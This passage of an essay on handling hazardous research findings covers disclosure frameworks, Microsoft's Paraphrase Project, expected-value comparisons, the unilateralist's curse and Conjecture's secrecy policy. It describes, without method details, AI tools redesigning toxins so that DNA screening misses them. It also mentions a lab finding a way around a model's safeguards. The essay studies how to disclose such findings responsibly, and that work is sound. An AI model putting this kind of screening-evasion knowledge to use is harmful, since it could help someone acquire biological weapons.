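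Filtering is most useful against people who want to misuse an open model and lack the data or skill to retrain it. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can also use filtering to restrict sensitive knowledge to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could leave the knowledge out of the model and let those users connect the model to a separate database that contains it.

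### When does hiding become deception or abuse?

A researcher can keep a result secret by declining to discuss it, but if she tells a colleague that the subject is a dead end when she knows it isn't, she is lying, and he may waste years or fail to prepare a defence. Readers of Aird and Shovelain's post proposed going further. One suggested promoting ideas that make a hazard seem ridiculous, and another suggested promoting an ideology under which hardly anyone would think to look for it. Either would make people worse at reasoning about a whole subject in order to hide one part of it. If the hazard later became urgent, a researcher who had made it seem ridiculous would have to persuade the public to take it seriously.

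Deception may not even work. O'Brien and colleagues tried training models on false biology in addition to filtering out the real documents. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps by familiarising them with the subject. A model trained on false biology might also mislead students who ask innocent questions.

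Coercion is a danger when the person who wants silence controls something the other person needs. Nonlinear's list of ways to avoid a Streisand effect runs from reducing visibility to threats and bribes, and a powerful scientist can threaten without meaning to. A student whose supervisor asks her to withdraw a thesis is less free to refuse than an established professor would be. For this reason, Szilard's idea of compensating young physicists and Breit's promise of eventual credit were good ones. Monitoring raises a similar problem, because a researcher who reports a rival group to the police or an intelligence service can't control what happens to its members. In some countries, an accusation could put them in prison.

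Secrecy also protects those who impose it from criticism. Nonlinear summarises an essay arguing that secrecy encourages corruption because insiders no longer have to justify their decisions to outsiders. The essay gives no examples, but the NSA, for instance, could have called a paper dangerous in the 1980s merely because it was inconvenient. A scientist who asks a journal to reject a competitor's paper on security grounds may likewise be motivated partly by self-interest, and may not realise it. She should at least tell the editor that she is a competitor and let a non-competitor examine the paper.

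## How do the options combine, and is there really one order?

A researcher who tries to keep others from a dangerous result has usually already decided what to do with her own copy of it, so she is using at least two responses at once. Aird and Shovelain expected this and wrote that their nine responses do not exclude one another. But they also arranged them in a single line from least to most extreme, as if a researcher only had to pick a point on a dial. In fact the responses answer six separate questions:

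| Question | Responses, with their place on the list |
|---|---|
| Should she develop the information? | Go ahead (1 and 2) or abstain (7) |
| What should she release? | All of it (1), a part (5) or nothing (2 and 7) |
| Who should get it? | Everyone (1) or chosen people (6) |
| When? | Now (1) or perhaps later (2) |
| In what words? | Careful framing (4) |
| What should she do about other people? | Monitor them (8) or make the result harder to find (9) |

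The third response, thinking more about the risks, helps with every question.

Answering one question leaves most of the others open. The engineer with the faulty sensor could send her full measurements to the manufacturer today and, next month, publish a plainly worded notice for plant operators that leaves out how someone might exploit the fault. Her plan combines a restricted audience, a delay, framing and partial release, so it has no single place on the list.

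Each option also has mild and severe forms. Dan Kaminsky planned to keep the details of his DNS flaw secret for 29 days after the patches came out, while MIRI withheld most of its new research indefinitely. Kaminsky's delay was less restrictive than permanently cutting a method from a paper, and MIRI's was far more restrictive, so no fixed ranking of delay and partial release can be right for both.

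One plan is clearly stricter than another only if it is at least as strict on every question and stricter on at least one. Suppose a researcher decides only what to release, to whom and when, and has three settings for each, such as "now", "after a fix" and "in ten years" for when. She has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans, which form 351 pairs. When two plans are compared on one question, 6 of the 9 combinations of settings make the first plan at least as strict as the second. Across three questions, that gives 6³ = 216 combinations. Removing the 27 that compare a plan with itself leaves 189 pairs in which one plan is clearly stricter. In the other 162 pairs, or 46%, each plan is stricter than the other on at least one question.

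A researcher can rank plans for handling a hazardous finding only by considering what matters for that particular finding. For example, keeping a software flaw secret for 90 days removes most of the danger if the maintainers can patch it in that time, but the same delay does almost nothing to reduce the danger from the sequence of a toxin that has no antitoxin.

### Where does delay belong?

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a shorter scale in July 2026, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. His "disclosure ladder" has four levels:

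- **L0, public:** the researcher releases her code, results and, where the law allows, her data.
- **L1, public with redactions:** she removes material that would give others a dangerous capability, such as the details of an attack, and records why.
- **L2, controlled access:** she shares the sensitive material with vetted people who will try to repeat the work or find faults in it.
- **L3, delayed release:** she announces now that she is withholding something and why, and releases it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

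| Response | Place on the 2020 list | Level on the 2026 ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 1 | L0 |
| Hold back or delay | 2 | L3 |
| Leave parts out | 5 | L1 |
| Choose the recipients | 6 | L2 |
| Abstain | 7 | None |

On both scales, leaving parts out is milder than choosing the recipients. But holding back is the second-mildest response on the list, while delay is the strictest level on the ladder.

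This is probably because the two scales measure different things. Aird and Shovelain start from a researcher deciding about her own work. If she finishes a project but doesn't share the result, she has given up little and can still do anything with it. Navaie is concerned with outsiders who need to check a claim that an AI system is safe. At L2 a few of them can examine the sensitive material, but at L3 they may all have to wait. Withholding a result is therefore mild for the researcher but severe for everyone who depends on it, and a single scale of severity can't show both.

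A third measure would give another order. Navaie's delayed release requires a public announcement, whereas someone following the 2020 list can withhold a result without telling anyone. Announcing a restriction lets others question it, but it can create an attention hazard. If the danger lies in a general idea, even a brief reason for withholding it may give the idea away. A partly redacted paper on a duller subject might reveal less than an L3 announcement.

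The levels can also overlap. A researcher can give vetted colleagues the sensitive material now (L2) and delay its public release (L3), much as software researchers tell maintainers about a flaw before anyone else. Navaie designed the ladder to protect trade secrets as well as dangerous information, so readers have to check the recorded reason, not just the level, to learn whether a company fears misuse or competition.

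The more useful part of Navaie's proposal is to separate the evidence for a claim from the capability the research provides. Drug companies publish their trial protocols and data on side effects, but not how they synthesise the drug. Similarly, an AI laboratory that found a way around a model's safeguards could publish its test plan and success rate but withhold the attack. This works less well when the dangerous detail is itself the evidence, as the mutations were in the bird flu papers.

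### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project used almost every option on the list. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for sequences resembling known dangerous ones. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that freely available AI tools could rewrite the sequence of a well-known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it, although the protein's predicted shape stayed much the same.

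| When | What the team did | Option |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Designed the sequences on computers but made none of the proteins | Developing one part and abstaining from another |
| October 2023 | Showed an early paper to a few trusted contacts, some in government | Restricted audience, for advice |
| From late 2023 | Worked with screening experts on patches | Countermeasure |
| The same ten months | Kept the work confidential | Delay |
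| About July 2024 | Told DNA suppliers around the world about the weakness and the patches | Restricted audience, for defence |
| December 2024 | Posted a preprint without many of the details | Partial release |
| Before journal publication | Consulted agencies, biosecurity bodies and policy experts | Thinking more about the risks |
| October 2025 | Published in *Science*, with sensitive data and code available on application | Partial release and restricted audience |

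According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up the paper at the workshop and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it. The team then borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security.

Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening programs, tested 10,000 redesigned versions of a toxin and told The Tech that they passed "like a hot knife through butter". Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that the major screening systems had a first patch within a week or two. But a patch that catches versions of one toxin may miss versions of another, so the team extended its tests to 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins under export control or similar restrictions and ten were viral proteins. The total was more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can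 slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

Before the patches, the programs differed widely, and some flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to work. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of those variants. The Tech reports that the patched software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences, and WBHM notes that a small fraction still got through.

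These results show that the software became better at recognising suspicious sequences, but they don't show how dangerous the original weakness was. Nobody had made the proteins, so nobody knew how many would have been toxic. A later study with some of the same researchers, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, investigated the question in the laboratory using harmless stand-in proteins. Michael Imperiale recommends looking for this kind of safer substitute before doing a risky experiment.

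### Who could the team safely tell?

Beal asked early on whom the team could safely tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the team thought anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. Beal compared keeping the finding from such a person to shutting a door after they have come in, though he saw no reason to leave it open for outsiders.

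This rule applies counterfactual rarity to one person at a time, and it is a sensible way to avoid pointless secrecy among specialists. But someone able to repeat the experiment might never have considered disguising a toxin, and she would learn the idea from the team. Her skill is also not evidence of her intentions. The team could use the rule to show that telling someone would add little to her technical ability, but they still needed a reason to trust her.

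Telling the suppliers was a much larger step. They belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. If each of 40 members independently had a 1% chance of leaking the finding, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The team waited until it could give the suppliers a solution along with the problem, so a leak then would have done less damage than one in 2023.

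### From a vague paper to three tiers

The fix took far less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann said on the podcast that the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to release and how. Some advisers wanted full openness so that other people could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint.

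The team first tried leaving out the sensitive details. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce. Horvitz gave a milder account on the podcast, saying that the peer reviewers asked for some of the withheld details. In both accounts, partial release was not enough by itself, as it had not been for the bird flu papers.

In 2012 the experts who met in Geneva concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the missing parts. This team had more time, and its suppliers already had the patches, so a slow system would not leave them undefended. The team arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to hold the sensitive material. On the podcast, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, also an author of the paper, described three tiers of material: the redesigned sequences,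 the sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged, and the code.

For each kind of material, the authors asked whether publishing it would help a malicious person more than the tools already available. This comparison also let them publish more. The *Science* paper contains much information that is missing from the preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. Alexanian said that even the preprint impressed biologists in January 2025 because its data made the argument concrete, while many earlier papers on the subject had offered little data.

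Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) sets out the terms of access:

- Applicants state their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material.
- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.
- IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides.
- If IBBIS can no longer run the scheme, another trusted organisation takes over.

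Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. Alexanian said that most people with a legitimate reason should be able to get access, and that anyone refused is told why and can respond. This process is better than that of the human genetic data committees Bloomfield and colleagues criticised, although the response goes to the same organisation that refused the applicant.

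According to Microsoft, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard before. The company and its partners described the scheme within days of its opening, too early for useful figures on requests, refusals or leaks. They also designed it, so their accounts are not independent. The accounts are good evidence that a journal, a company and a non-profit can agree on such a system, but not that it keeps out people who would misuse the information or gives legitimate users access quickly enough.

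A comment on Aird and Shovelain's post helps explain why the project needed both a delay and lasting restrictions. The commenter distinguished information that loses most of its value to an adversary when a particular activity ends from information that stays harmful afterwards. Loose guidelines can protect the first kind until the activity is over, but the second kind needs detailed, permanent rules. Knowledge that the screening weakness existed was mostly of the first kind, since it mattered much less once suppliers had the patches. A record of sequences that still escaped the patched software would remain useful to an attacker, so a committee needed to control access to it.

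### Which options support each other?

Delay and countermeasures are the clearest example of options that combine. A delay mostly postpones the harm unless somebody uses the time to build a defence, and publishing before that defence is ready leaves people exposed.

Building the countermeasure can also create more hazardous information. To check that the patches worked broadly, the Paraphrase team had to expand its redesigns from one toxin to 72 proteins. This improved the defence but also left the team with a much larger collection of designs to guard. A team that plans a countermeasure should therefore decide where to keep such by-products before it makes them.

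Partial release works well with a restricted audience, because a vetted group can check and use what the public version leaves out. The Californian botulism researchers had no such arrangement for their sequence.

Restricted access itself combines several safeguards. Feldman and colleagues argue that checking users' identities is not enough without monitoring, because a verified user may gradually start to misuse a tool. Monitoring without identity checks may detect the misuse but can't show who was responsible. NTI's *Risky Business* similarly argues that an early method of screening requests to AI protein-design tools may do more if developers pair it with programmes for trusted users, such as those OpenAI has set up for GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic for Claude Science. One reason is that a strict filter is easier to accept if honest scientists it blocks can apply for verified access.

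Measures that control information also need support from measures that control its use. Alexanian pointed out that a biological design can do no harm until someone makes it, so checks on DNA orders can still stop a person who has obtained the design. Wittmann warned against relying on these checks alone. They currently depend largely on resemblance to known proteins, and a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist will be a significant challenge. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience wanted the whole study repeated every six months because the AI tools it used were already two years old. Checks that need updating this often give less reason to relax the other restrictions than a software patch that permanently fixes a flaw.

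### Improving the groups that may use the information

All these combinations depend on the people who run them, so it may help to make those people more altruistic or more capable, as Aird and Shovelain suggest. A well-meaning group can still cause a leak if it lacks competence. Better laboratory skills make a careful group safer, but they may only help a careless one reach a dangerous result sooner. Helping a group handle hazardous information, by teaching it to recognise hazards or giving it somewhere to report them, avoids most of this problem because it adds little to the group's ability to do harm.

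IBBIS wants to build channels for AI developers to tell the people responsible for defences about a new weakness before publishing it. A working paper from RAND's Meselson Center notes that many institutions lack a systematic way to decide whether to disclose such findings, and offers scientists, funders and research managers a framework for assessing them. The Paraphrase team hopes its example will save others most of the time it spent. If it does, the time saved may matter more than the patches, which will go out of date.

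Incentives also need attention, because better disclosure procedures do not by themselves lead people to do defensive work. Alexanian said that she and Diggans receive alerts about dozens of new papers applying AI to biology each week, but see one that applies such methods to biosecurity only about once or twice a year.

### Which options conflict?

Abstaining conflicts with building defences. If Horvitz and Wittmann had decided not to redesign any toxins, suppliers would have had nothing to test their software with, and somebody else could have found the same weakness with the same free tools. The conflict is smaller when a project has separable parts. The Paraphrase team needed the sequences to improve the software but not the toxins, so it could abstain from making the toxins without weakening the defence much. Adamala and colleagues would similarly allow research on detecting mirror bacteria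 but not the bacteria themselves. Separating the parts is much harder when a vaccine developer has to work with the dangerous virus.

Discreet monitoring conflicts with public warnings. Someone quietly following a field learns from its papers, talks and job advertisements. A public warning gives any group that intends to carry on a reason to stop publishing, so the monitor may lose sight of the people she most needs to watch. But a warning also recruits many more people to watch, and it may persuade well-intentioned groups to stop. Since she can monitor discreetly before a warning but not after it, it usually makes sense to find out who is close to the result before going public. She should not wait so long that the warning arrives after the result.

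Secrecy also makes it harder to get good advice. Each additional expert may notice a danger or benefit that the others missed, but could also leak the finding. The Paraphrase team reduced this conflict by consulting widely about publication only after the patches were in place. Before then, when a leak would have been more dangerous, the team had to rely on fewer opinions when deciding what to do.

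### Why is it easier to become more open?

The Paraphrase team told a few contacts first, then the suppliers, then published a preprint and finally a fuller paper. It could have stopped at any stage, but it could not have gone through them in reverse, because withdrawing a finding requires the cooperation of everyone who has a copy, and any one of them can release it. If 20 people have a file and each independently has a 95% chance of deleting every copy when asked, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Once a paper is published, the researcher doesn't know who all the people with copies are, so can't ask them.

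Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative applies this reasoning to infectious disease data. She thinks trying to redact data already on the internet is likely to be futile and could harm research and public health systems that rely on them. She would instead manage access to new data. Scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological AI models will need, so society can still start cautiously with those.

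The asymmetry is weaker when the researcher keeps control of what people use. A company that hosts an AI model can tighten its rules later, though it can't make users forget what they have already learned from it. Careful wording is in between, because an author can correct an alarming press release, but the newspapers that printed the first version may ignore the correction.

The main exception to the rule of starting cautiously is when delay can do irreversible harm. A researcher can end a delay whenever she likes, but she can't undo its effects on people who needed her result sooner. During an outbreak, the delay may kill more people than the information would have endangered.

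Somebody has to make the move towards openness, even when it is easy. Microsoft's endowment and its plan for a successor to IBBIS cover storage, but the provision for declassification "when risks subside" sets no date on which anyone must check whether they have. Navaie requires a date or condition for reconsidering a restriction, and a fixed date is safer because it arrives even if nobody is watching for the condition.

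## How should one choose, and who should decide?

When a restriction reaches its review date, the reviewer needs a way to compare keeping it with lifting it. One way is to estimate the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The estimates will be rough, especially for harms that have never happened, but writing them down shows which estimates the decision depends on.

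### A comparison with invented numbers

In an invented example, publishing a finding would bring 10 units of benefit and a 2% chance of 1,000 units of harm. Telling only defenders would keep 7 of the 10 units and cut the chance of harm to 0.2%. Abstaining would bring neither benefit nor harm.

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value | Net value if others publish anyway with probability 60% |
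|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 10 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | −10 | −4 |
| Tell only defenders | 7 | 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 | +5 | +2 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the researcher's choice makes no difference if others publish. Her choice then matters only in the remaining 40% of cases, so every value falls to 40% of its original size and the ranking stays the same. When others are likely to publish the same finding, less depends on her choice, which is a good reason to spend less time on the decision but isn't a reason to publish.

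Rarity changes the ranking only if the benefit and the harm depend differently on what others do. Suppose attackers would need years to use the finding, so a rival's paper a few months later would serve them just as well, but defenders could use those months well. If the rival publishes, the researcher's earlier paper adds no harm and still brings, say, 8 units of benefit. Publishing is now worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 8 = +0.8, which is better than abstaining, though telling only defenders may well be better than either. Conversely, if attackers can act within days and defenders need months, publishing first adds harm, while the rival's paper would have brought most of the benefit anyway.

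Shevlane and Dafoe would leave the 60% out, because it partly reflects other groups making the same calculation. Leaving it out doesn't change the choice in the table, but it does in the second example, where including the 60% turns publishing from a loss into a small gain.

The least reliable number is the 2% chance that publishing causes the harm. If telling only defenders always cuts that chance to a tenth, publishing is best when the chance is below about 0.33%, telling only defenders is best from there up to 7%, and abstaining is best above that. The researcher could therefore be wrong about the 2% by a factor of three in either direction and still choose correctly.

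This tolerance disappears when the possible harm is extreme. If the harm were 1,000,000 units, telling defenders would be better than abstaining only if the chance of it causing that harm were below seven in a million, and nobody can estimate the risk of a leak that precisely. For a danger such as mirror bacteria, it makes more sense to ask whether the benefits are available another way.

### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders more?

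Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework gives a researcher factors to consider before guessing such probabilities. One is whether attackers would get the knowledge without her, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. She should consider less capable attackers as well as the most capable, because a government that spreads disinformation may employ people who could do the research themselves, but many other wrongdoers have no such staff.

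She should then ask whether attackers would read and understand the publication, and how much more they would need to use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and skill. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, a description of a detector may show them how to evade it.

The defenders' side begins with the same question of whether they would have known anyway. A warning is redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, but valuable if it identifies one hidden weakness among many. Its value also depends on three further things:

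- **How many more people will work on a solution.** An alarm that nobody acts on does not improve defence.
- **Whether a good solution exists.** Some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted every attempt at a vaccine. A drone can approach an oil facility from so many directions that nobody can simply block its path.
- **How much it costs to spread the solution.** The owner of a website can fix it in one place, but other remedies require millions of people to change their equipment or habits.

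Nuclear engineering in the 1960s does badly on almost all of these criteria. A blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge would have helped a country build a bomb, but it would not have helped a neighbouring country build better shelters.

The case for openness is much stronger for software flaws, and AI researchers have often borrowed their arguments from software security. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code. The team reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own model, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy offered little protection. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later defended the immediate release of his own team's model by arguing that such models were dangerous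 and that this made openness more important. He may have had good reasons for changing his mind, but if a researcher would publish in either case, his estimate of the danger isn't affecting his decision.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these arguments apply to AI, mainly because AI can imitate people and so exploit social habits, which are on average harder to change than software. A common answer is to detect the imitation, but Grover's developers found that once a detector had filtered out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do this filtering too. A system for catching imitated voices might have to monitor telephone calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Telling the public to be suspicious is easier, but people who learn to distrust fake text may come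 to distrust true text as well.

Software security and AI research also differ in who would make a discovery without the publication. Attackers can often find software flaws themselves, but few people outside AI research could have come up with the insights in AI papers. Some of the defenders against AI misuse are large technology companies with many researchers of their own, so they may gain less from a publication than attackers do.

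Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They offer no measurements, and they consider only deliberate misuse, leaving out benefits such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories. Their argument is a convincing reason not to assume that openness helps defenders, but it is weaker as a prediction about any particular paper, since even OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. Software has also become a less reassuring model for publishing AI research since 2020, because attackers can now turn a patch into an attack much faster.

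### Is it worth thinking longer?

Thinking more about the risks, the third response on Aird and Shovelain's list, is worthwhile only if it could change what the researcher does. Suppose the researcher in the invented example expects further study to show that the chance of harm from publishing is either 1% or 3%. Telling only defenders is the best option in both cases, so she gains nothing by waiting for the answer.

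Suppose instead that studying the finding has an 80% chance of showing it to be harmless and a 20% chance of showing that the chance of harm is 10%. The average chance of harm is still 2%. After the study, she can publish in the first case, for 10 units, and abstain in the second, because telling defenders would be worth 7 − 10 = −3. Her expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, compared with 5 for telling defenders at once. The study is therefore worth up to 3 units, and she should do it if the delay would lose her less than that.

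Besides causing delay, assessing a hazard can create new risks. To judge a danger properly, a researcher may have to work out how someone would exploit it, and a careful list of methods may help an attacker more than the original finding would. She can reduce this risk by recording her conclusion without the methods, but a later reviewer will then find it harder to check. Consulting other people also spreads the information further. If every result needs a long assessment, researchers have less time for the defensive work that the assessments are meant to protect.

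One way to limit these drawbacks is to restrict the doubtful part of a project while investigating it. Conjecture, a company that worked on AI safety, suggested this to its employees in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). An employee who worries about an experiment in a public project can move it into a secret one, study how dangerous it is, and move it back if it proves safe.

### The unilateralist's curse

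Even a researcher who thinks for a long time can be wrong about whether a finding is safe to publish, and the more people who have the finding, the more likely it is that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose that five people independently make a discovery that nobody should publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes it. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it arises even when everyone means well.

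The 41% figure holds only if the five judge independently. If they all rely on the same safety review, a mistake in it will mislead them all, and the probability is closer to 10%.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem with the winner's curse at auctions. The winner may well have paid too much, because every other potential bidder thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the person who publishes is usually the one who thought the danger was smallest.

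To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which members of a group who could each act alone should be less willing to do so than their own judgement suggests. They consider three ways to follow it. Members can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. Each can privately adjust her judgement to account for the fact that her decision to publish makes a difference only if all the others decide not to. Or each can defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote even when she disagrees with it.

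The private correction can be very large. Suppose the finding was equally likely to be safe or dangerous at the outset, and each person also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe finding dangerous. A researcher who judges it safe, and doesn't know what the others concluded, should be 90% confident. If she then learns that the other four judged it dangerous, the odds that it is safe fall to 9 × (1/9)⁴, or 1 to 729. In practice she may know only that the others haven't published, which tells her much less because they may be busy or may not have finished.

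She can make this correction without telling anyone about the finding. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility suffer less from the unilateralist's curse, and that people are wrong to think it applies to all agents alike.

Deferring to a group works only if the group has a sensible voting rule. The table below uses the earlier assumption of five people and a 10% chance of error in either direction.

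| Rule | Chance of publishing a dangerous finding | Chance of withholding a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto replaces the curse with the opposite error, in which the most pessimistic member decides for the group. If safe and dangerous findings are equally common, a veto for everyone is better than a majority vote only when wrongly publishing is more than about 47 times as bad as wrongly withholding. That may be true for a possible pandemic virus but is unlikely for the engineer's faulty sensor.

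The main objection to conformity is that it can silence the one person who has noticed something important. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. If Leo Szilard, for example, had deferred to the leading British physicists in 1935, he would have stopped warning about nuclear chain reactions a few years before the discovery of fission made his concern urgent.

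The historical record is a biased sample, though. People remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget most of those who were wrong, and they rarely hear about a danger that quiet restraint prevented. A researcher who thinks her colleagues are underestimating a danger can also privately warn someone able to reduce it, as Szilard tried to do, without making anything public. Deferring to others makes the most sense when deciding whether to publish, because publication can't be undone, and the least sense when deciding whether to give a private warning.

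### Who should decide?

A vote protects against the curse only if the voters include everyone able to publish. If five separate groups hold a finding and each takes its own majority vote among five members, each group has about a 0.9% chance of wrongly publishing. Because the groups still act alone, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 4%, though this is far lower than 41%.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
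|---|---|---|
| The researcher | She knows the work, and nobody else has to learn about it | She may want the credit, and she may be the most optimistic person who has the finding |
| Trusted colleagues | They can catch obvious mistakes within days | She chooses them, and they may think as she does |
| Her organisation | It can apply one rule to everybody and punish leaks | It may profit from the decision |
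| A review committee | Outsiders can question the reasons and record them | It is slower, and more people learn the secret |

For a small concern, consulting two or three colleagues is usually enough. A larger one calls for a group that can overrule the researcher, and she is unlikely to set one up quickly once she has a dangerous result.

Conjecture tried to prepare for information hazards by publishing a policy in July 2022. Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2, had founded the company with two others that March. The policy covered information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. Employees labelled each project secret, private or public. Only named people could know about a secret project, while a private one was open to particular groups. Leahy, as coordinator,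 had access to everything.

Under Conjecture's rules, restricting a project was much easier than releasing it. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Making a private project public required agreement from every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company was still recruiting these outsiders, who were a valuable addition because they had less to gain from its success. But requiring unanimity makes release harder as a project grows. If each member independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, three members would all approve a safe result 73% of the time, but ten would do so only 35% of the time.

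Under the policy, Leahy also decided whether a leak was intentional, and intentional leaks meant dismissal. If Leahy was the suspect, his deputy would decide. Giving one person that much authority can keep decisions consistent, but it also causes delays when several teams need his permission to talk to somebody.

Conjecture hoped that other organisations would copy its policy. Its *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reports that many people had expressed support, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted such a policy privately. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. This illustrates a weakness of leaving secrets with a small company, though it doesn't show that the policy failed. Former employees still know the secrets, and there may be nobody left with the authority to release those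 that have become harmless. Microsoft's arrangement for another organisation to take over the Paraphrase Project's data is a sensible answer to this problem.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) say in *How to design an AI ethics board* that they expect most AI companies to have unpublished policies like Conjecture's. They suggest that a company could ask an ethics board to write such a policy and to review particular publications. How much this helps would depend on whether the board has the necessary expertise and resources, and whether its decisions bind the company. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it.

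A company can also ignore its board. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned in 2022. Google closed an advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, following objections to some of the members. A board that reviewed publications could fail in the same ways, though neither of these disputes was about publishing research.

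The fullest proposal for a review committee is in Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which also contains the 2026 disclosure ladder. The committee would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. Before restricting anything, they would complete and sign a template with five parts:

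1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, controlled access or another measure could reduce the risk.
4. Which level of the disclosure ladder applies.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

Any missing part is a reason not to approve the restriction. The committee would also record the level, the review date, the kind of material withheld and its members' names in a public log. Anyone could appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee is not independent enough, or the review date has passed. A second committee would then hear the appeal, and at least half of its members would be new to the case.

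The template is a big improvement on private discretion because outsiders know that a decision was made, who made it and when it expires. But it has no place for what other people lose if the material stays hidden. A committee could fill in all five parts honestly and still restrict something that defenders badly need. Adding a sixth part that lists the people who would lose out and how they would get the information would fix this.

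The other difficulties are harder to remove. A person who appeals may have to dispute a threat she is not allowed to read about. A thief could learn from the log who has seen the material, and even the category may hint at the finding. The lead researcher also votes on her own work, although the others can outvote her. Navaie tested a scoring system for his wider code on eight published papers, but that test shows little about how a committee would handle a real dispute.

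### Is "information hazard" sometimes an excuse?

Navaie proposed the committee partly because he feared that the exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". The fear is reasonable, because a company can call a result dangerous when it is only embarrassing or commercially valuable. Asking the company about its motives won't help much. Bostrom observed that people rarely call themselves obscurantists openly, and those who benefit from a secret may sincerely believe they are protecting the public.

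Secrecy may also outlast its usefulness. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* describes how an organisation can gain a good reputation when its early secret successes become public, while its later decline stays hidden. The post concludes that secrecy should be a rare, short-term measure. This mechanism is plausible but hard to test, because the failures it predicts would be secret.

One safeguard is to define the hazard narrowly. Conjecture's policy explicitly excluded risks to the company's public relations or reputation. Under the policy, employees also had to admit, if asked directly, that they were following a policy that hid things, and explain why. Both rules were good. But one of the policy's main examples of a hazard was a faster way to train AI models, which would also be worth a lot of money to a company that kept it secret. So a narrow definition can't show whether a company is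 keeping something secret for safety or for profit.

The facts an organisation withholds help show whether it is protecting the public or itself. The maker of a faulty sensor has a good reason to hide how someone could trigger a false reading, but not how long it has known about the fault. Another sign is whether the organisation uses the finding itself. If a laboratory calls a training method too dangerous to publish and then uses it in its own products, it should have to explain why the method is dangerous only when others use it.

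A hazard can be real even when the organisation restricting the information has a selfish motive. A company can profit from hiding a method that would help someone cause harm, and a rival that demands its release may be just as self-interested. An independent reviewer should therefore ask whether the restriction would still be justified if an organisation with nothing to gain held the same finding.

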